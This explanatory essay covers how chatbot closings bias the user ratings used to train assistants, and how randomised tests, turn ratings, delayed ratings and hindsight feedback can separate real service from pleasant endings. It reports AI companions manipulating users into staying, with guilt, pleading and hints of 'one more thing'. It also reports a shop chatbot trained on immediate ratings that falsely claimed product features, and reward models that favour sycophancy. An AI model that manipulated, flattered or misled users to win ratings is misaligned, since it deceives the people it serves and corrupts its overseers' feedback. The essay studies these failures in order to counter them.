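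| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |

People left soonest after the pleasant goodbye. People who stayed longer did so out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. Of 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

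Training on time spent rewards an assistant for delaying the goodbye, while training on end-of-conversation ratings rewards it for making the goodbye pleasant. Meta's prediction of whether a user will continue counts a reply as a success if the user writes again within ten minutes, so the last reply of every conversation counts as a failure, however kind it is. A thumbs-up signal would often count the same reply as a success.

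Delaying the goodbye can lose a company users later. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with either one of the manipulative replies or "Okay. That's all for now". On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 70 after the reply that claimed to need the user and 74 after the one that described grabbing the user's arm. It averaged 43 after the hint of one more thing, so the most effective way of keeping people in the conversation did not detectably increase their intention to leave the app. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they suspect manipulation.

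### What weakens the pressure

Many ratings never affect an assistant's endings. Some companies keep them out of training, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's session survey. Others train mainly on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a conversation and chooses the better of two possible next replies. A common reward model for comparisons, which Nie and colleagues use, assumes that

probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

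where r is the score of a reply and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Anything that the earlier conversation adds to both scores cancels out in the subtraction. A satisfied user's thanks therefore cannot make a warm reply look better than a plain one. The annotator could still prefer the warm reply, but she had no problem that needed solving and was not the person the goodbye was meant to please. Nie and colleagues also filtered out pairs with large differences in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on them.

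A company could also learn from what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages, which software sorts into positive, neutral and negative feedback on the previous reply. Useful feedback is sparse, and some of it is unfair, as when a user complains about a refusal that was correct. But the method avoids rewarding the assistant's goodbye, since no user message follows it. If a user writes "thanks, that worked", the credit goes to the answer that worked.

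Developers can also limit the reward model directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests reward models that score replies on a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight. When the researchers fitted the weights to another model's judgments, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind those judgments discouraged it. Penalising sycophancy made the scores depend much less on whether users had said they liked or disliked a text. A developer could probably do the same for cheerful closings by setting their weight to zero or below, but only after noticing the problem.

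Users may also solve part of the problem by ignoring stock cheerfulness. In the customer service experiments described earlier, a cheerful tone did not improve chatbots' ratings. A cheerful line that appears under every answer soon stops feeling kind, and Meta's annotators mark replies that repeat a familiar template. If users discount such lines, training on their ratings will no longer reward them.

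People are less reliable at noticing what a warm tone hides. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, replying to each as a default assistant, a friend and a therapist. The friend version more often endorsed the user's own view of who was to blame, while the therapist version more often offered another way of seeing things. Untrained raters found the versions similarly helpful and caught only 60 per cent of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had identified. A traveller might well tire of being told that the assistant loved helping her, yet not notice that a sympathetic reply had left out the answer.

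The best field evidence on whether users get tired of cheerfulness is ambiguous. Emoji use in Meta's characters rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions. Nie and colleagues link the twelfth version's poor results partly to its heavy emoji use, and they changed their annotator instructions to reduce it. But the eleventh version was one of their most successful, with engagement 18.2 per cent deeper than in the previous version.

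## How to tell whether an ending raised the rating

Each new version of Meta's characters changed more than the emojis, so engagement could have changed for many reasons. To find out how a closing affects ratings, a company has to change only the closing.

### Changing only the closing

The rail company could let each chat run as usual until the user says she is leaving. Its software would then randomly choose a warm goodbye or a plain one, such as "You can reopen this chat at any time", and open the rating box. Because the software chooses after the earlier turns, those turns can differ between the two groups only by chance. In Tartan's comparison, the groups could differ for other reasons, because the way users asked to leave affected which ending they got.

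*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* shows that the design is practical. Its experiment randomised replies to people's goodbyes, although it measured how long they stayed, not how they rated the chat. To find goodbyes in real chats, the researchers compiled 60 expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl", and searched whole conversations for them, since a user might try to leave and then get drawn back in. A test of closings should randomise users at their first goodbye and keep them in the same group whatever happens next.

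A company should also test both closings at the same time. When Smith and colleagues paid workers to rate chatbots, the scores depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were available. A company that compares this month's ratings with last month's could mistake that kind of change for the effect of a new closing.

A conversation rating alone cannot show why a closing worked, so the company needs two more measurements. One is a turn rating for every reply, including the closing. The other is a conversation rating that users give a couple of days later, when a brief lift in mood has passed but the memory of the ending is still fairly fresh. If "gain" means the average score with the warm closing minus the average score with the plain one, then roughly

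added pleasure = gain in the average of the turn ratings

extra weight in memory = gain two days later − added pleasure

mood = gain straight away − gain two days later

In the traveller's made-up example, the average of her feelings rose by 0.14, the remembered value by 0.32 and the score she gave by 0.52. Under the formulas, 0.14 of the rise in her score would come from pleasure, 0.18 from memory and 0.20 from mood.

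The table shows what each route predicts if the warm closing scores one point higher than the plain one in a ten-turn chat. A question about something unrelated, such as how satisfied users are with their phones, works like the consumer survey in the 1978 gift experiment.

| Measurement | Added pleasure only | Pleasure plus extra weight in memory | Pleasure plus mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the turn ratings | Up 0.1 | Up 0.1 | Up 0.1 |
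| Conversation rating straight away | Up about 0.1 | Up by more | Up by more |
| Conversation rating two days later | Up about 0.1 | Still up by more | Back to about 0.1 |
| Rating of something unrelated | No change | No change | Up |

The same user should not give all of these ratings, because rating every turn weakens the effect of order, and someone who has already scored the chat may repeat that score two days later. The company should therefore randomly assign each user to rate the turns, the whole chat immediately, or the whole chat only later. The formulas are still approximate, because a better mood could also raise the turn rating of the closing, and a user's wish to repay the assistant's kindness could be mistaken for mood if it fades quickly.

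Two checks are easy to run. Ratings of the turns before the closing should be the same in both groups, and if they aren't, the randomisation has gone wrong. The share of users who give a rating should also be the same, because a warm closing that persuades more of the pleased users to give one would raise the average without changing anyone's opinion.

Asking people to compare two complete chats side by side could miss the effect of an ending. Real users see only one closing, and people in the early experiments who compared a long and a short episode directly mostly avoided the mistakes they made when judging one at a time. Smith and colleagues did find that side-by-side comparisons were good at revealing differences in length, probably because people could see both versions.

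### How many conversations the test needs

The usual formula for comparing two averages is

ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose the company wants to detect a gain of 0.3 points, slightly less than the gain Tartan's team reported, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4. It needs about 342 rated conversations per group. If 43 per cent of users give a rating, that means about 800 conversations per group, or 1,600 in all.

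Both inputs come from the 2017 socialbot that Fang and colleagues built, and either could be different for a modern assistant. The final scores that Smith and colleagues collected had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3, which would reduce the requirement to between 112 and 295 ratings per group. A company should use its own figures. It should also check how many users already give the top score, because no goodbye could raise those ratings. For the 2017 bot that share was 40 per cent, so an average gain of 0.3 would require a gain of 0.5 among everyone else.

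Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. A gain of 0.1, roughly what added pleasure alone would produce in the table, takes about 3,080 ratings per group, or 7,200 conversations. Separating mood from memory also takes many ratings, because it means comparing two gains, each with its own uncertainty. If a gain of 0.3 vanished after two days, the company would need about 684 ratings in each of four groups to detect the change. If the gain only shrank to 0.1, it would need about 1,540 per group.

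Goodbyes are also uncommon. If they are as rare as on the app Flourish, the company would need about 14,000 chats to find 1,600 with a goodbye. That is still manageable, since the 2017 bot had that many chats in about three days. But the results would apply only to people who say goodbye. To learn about the others, the company could randomise whether the assistant adds a warm line whenever it seems to have finished answering. Some users would carry on talking, though, so the line would not end those chats.

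### Averaging the turn ratings

If the test shows that closings raise scores by more than the pleasure they add, the company can try to keep that extra gain out of its training data. For example, it could train on the average of the turn ratings instead of the conversation rating. The goodbye in a ten-turn chat would then count for a tenth of the score, however vividly the user remembers it.

The average can fail to reflect important problems, though. Without the closing, the traveller's chat averaged 0.56, above neutral, although she never got her ticket changed. Smith and colleagues note that some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, appear only over several turns. In their study, telling two chatbots apart took much more paid time with turn ratings than with final scores, even though final scores varied more from one batch to the next. Combining the two was slightly faster than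 using final scores alone.

Asking for a rating after every reply also interrupts the chat, and many users would ignore the requests. The evaluator in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* predicts ratings instead. For each user, it stores a description of what separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and it gives a reason with each score. A company could check those reasons for praise of the assistant's tone, but this would work only if the evaluator were accurate about closings, which are a small part of what it scores.

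A more basic difficulty is that each reply also has an ending. Users rate a reply after reading its last sentence, so "Hope that helps!" could raise a turn rating just as a goodbye raises a conversation rating. Suppose a warm last line adds 0.1 to the rating of any reply. In a ten-reply conversation, using it only in the last reply raises the average by 0.01, while using it in every reply raises the average by 0.1. Averaging turn ratings would then reduce the reward for a warm goodbye and increase the reward for warm lines in every reply, until users got tired of them.

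### Hiding the ending

A company could also remove the closing before anyone scores the conversation. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested something similar on single replies. They took pairs of replies in which people or models had marked the better one, cut off the later part of every reply, and trained reward models on what was left. They then measured how often each model picked the better of two replies in a standard test.

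| Training data | Full replies | First half | First 40% | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (replies written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Cutting the second half of each reply barely changed the overall score or improved it, which suggests that a reward model can learn most of what it needs without seeing how replies end. But with the Skywork data, keeping only the first half lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 81 to 73 per cent, while raising accuracy on reasoning from 70 to 78 per cent. Qi and colleagues warn that learning from openings alone may improve test scores while moving assistants further from what people want. They cut replies at a fixed fraction of their length, and did not examine cheerful last lines or the closing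 turns of conversations.

Users' scores still include the effect of the closing even if it is cut from the reward model's input. If warm goodbyes add 0.3 to ratings, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever in the earlier turns tends to come before them, which could be a successful answer or a friendly tone from the start. The company would do better to ask for the rating before the goodbye, or to have someone who was not in the chat rate a transcript without it, though an outside rater would not know whether the answer solved the user's problem.

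Hiding the ending from a reward model also hides anything useful in it. Long answers often finish with the conclusion, a warning or the next step, and a model that never sees these can't reward the assistant for writing them well. It also can't penalise a manipulative farewell.

If the company always ignores the last turn, the assistant can also learn in training to move its compliments to the second-to-last. Cutting a random number of turns makes the new ending harder to predict, but the assistant could still learn to be cheerful throughout. No choice of where to cut solves this, so the company should repeat the randomised test after training and apply it to every reply, not only goodbyes. In a small random share of chats, software could delete sentences that express only warmth from each reply before the user sees it. If ratings are lower in those chats than in others, but users solve their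 problems just as often, part of the assistant's score comes from its tone.

### Asking later or asking about mood

The rating taken two days after the chat, which the test uses to measure mood, could also replace the immediate rating in training. By then the user's passing mood would be gone, and they might know whether the answer was right. A longer delay would reduce the weight of the ending, but the user would also forget more of the rest of the chat.

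Fewer people answer when they are asked later. If one user in ten replies to a follow-up message, the basic test needs about 3,400 conversations per group instead of 800. Loyal users and angry users are probably more likely to reply, so the scores may not represent everyone. A user who talks to an assistant several times a day may also not remember which chat the question is about. The company could show her the transcript, but it would need to leave out the goodbye so that she doesn't see it again.

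Even a company that asks for a rating only once should record how long after the interaction each user answers. Li and colleagues did this with their hospital patients and note that it takes one timestamp per person. Their patients started the questionnaire between 0.7 and 26 minutes after the consultation, and the delay had no reliable relationship with any of the ratings. That fits the idea that peaks and endings influence ratings for much longer than half an hour, though the researchers did not assign patients to different delays.

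Another countermeasure, suggested by the 1983 weather experiment, is to ask users "How are you feeling right now?" before asking about the chat, so that they discount their mood. This may do little against a cheerful closing, because the misattribution result is uncertain and applied only to bad moods.

Asking about mood first could give it more influence on the score, as happened with dating in the experiment that Schwarz and Strack reported. The company can test whether the question increases or reduces mood's influence by randomising it along with the closing. If the question reduces that influence, the warm closing will raise ratings by less among users who answer it. Detecting a fall in the closing's effect from 0.3 to zero would again take about 684 ratings in each of four groups.

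A question about mood is more useful at the start of the chat. Judging by Tartan's users, opening mood might explain up to a tenth of the variation in ratings, and adjusting for it would reduce the required sample by the same proportion, from 342 to about 308 per group. The company should not adjust for mood measured after the closing, because this would remove part of the effect it is trying to measure.

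### Waiting for the outcome

Delaying the rating helps most when the user learns something in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen next, and that an assistant can raise those expectations with false promises. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the chat. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

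They also prove that a longer view gives a more accurate comparison. Suppose each step after the chat counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than one, and the benefit of a step can vary by at most R. Comparing two assistants by the first N steps then misjudges the true difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

When γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result is about outcomes and assumes that raters judge them sensibly, so it does not cover a rater who remembers the goodbye better than the rest of the chat.

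In the main experiments, a shop's chatbot knew three products' features, which customers could not see. A language model played customers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. It chose a product and then said which of two shops had served it better. In the hindsight version, before comparing the shops, it learned whether the product it bought had the feature. The researchers scored the real benefit as −1 for a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price paid.

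Training on immediate feedback taught one chatbot to claim features that products lacked. Its simulated customers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average benefit was −0.71. After hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the average benefit was 0.18. In a later test, 200 people shopped with a different chatbot trained in one of these two ways.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
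|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given straight after the chat did not distinguish the two chatbots. A company would need more than 6,000 ratings per group to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably, and the gap favours the chatbot that misled people. That chatbot's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with the real benefit.

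This is strong evidence that waiting for an outcome can expose false promises, but only indirect evidence about the effect of cheerful goodbyes. Raters in the hindsight version still knew how the conversation had gone. An outcome gives them a firm fact to judge by, so tone should matter less, but when two chats lead to the same outcome, a kind last line could still earn one of them a higher rating.

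Most of the training feedback also depends on how well a language model imitates customers. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each one, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70 per cent, so the check rules out only a poor imitation.

Ratings made in hindsight also miss some problems. One chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The dishwasher suited the customer, who had no reason to complain because buyers learned only about the product they bought. Telling raters about every option would fix this, but in real life users rarely find out about the choices they missed. The traveller might be pleased with a later ticket and never learn that a cheaper one was available.

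Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some consequences unfold over many stages and are hard to simulate. A rail company can easily check the outcome, since its records show whether the ticket changed. A user who asks for advice about a career or an illness may not know the outcome for years, if ever, and by then many other things will have affected it.

### When a popular closing is worth keeping

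A closing that raises ratings may do so because it is useful. Li and colleagues distinguish three parts of the end of a hospital visit: clear instructions about what to do next, a printed or scanned reminder, and the patient's feeling of being settled. About 55 per cent of their patients worried that they would forget the instructions after leaving, so a reminder met a real need. The ratings probably have a halo effect, so the survey cannot show how much each part contributed to satisfaction.

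A closing message can contain a summary, a deadline or the next step, or only good wishes. One way to tell the difference is to delete the closing and ask what the user could no longer do. Another is to check whether the same words would fit any other conversation. A traveller who isn't told "Your ticket is still for the 9.15, and you can change it at the station until 9.00" may miss her chance to change it, while leaving out "Have a lovely trip!" loses her only a moment's pleasure.

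Information can be misleading too. A summary that wrongly confirms a booking would please users more than an honest one, just as the simulated users in the booking experiment were more pleased when the assistant hid its errors. A promise of "one more thing" sounds informative but only delays the user. The company therefore has to check that a closing is true and complete, and that it lets the user leave.

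The company can test information and warmth together by randomly assigning users to a plain closing, one with the next step, one with good wishes or one with both. If the two effects simply add up, the 684 ratings needed to test one change are enough to test both, because half of all users see each change. Ratings alone should not decide the result, so the company should also count how many users finish what they came to do and how many return with the same question.

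If good wishes raise ratings but change neither of those counts, the company can keep them for the small pleasure they give, without counting the rest of the gain as better service. Whether a kinder memory is a further benefit depends on who is right in the dispute about colonoscopy endings. Stating the next step may produce the opposite result. A traveller who reads, just before the rating box opens, that her ticket is still for the wrong train may well give a lower score than she would after a cheerful goodbye. If more travellers then manage to change their tickets, the company should keep that closing even though it lowered ratings.
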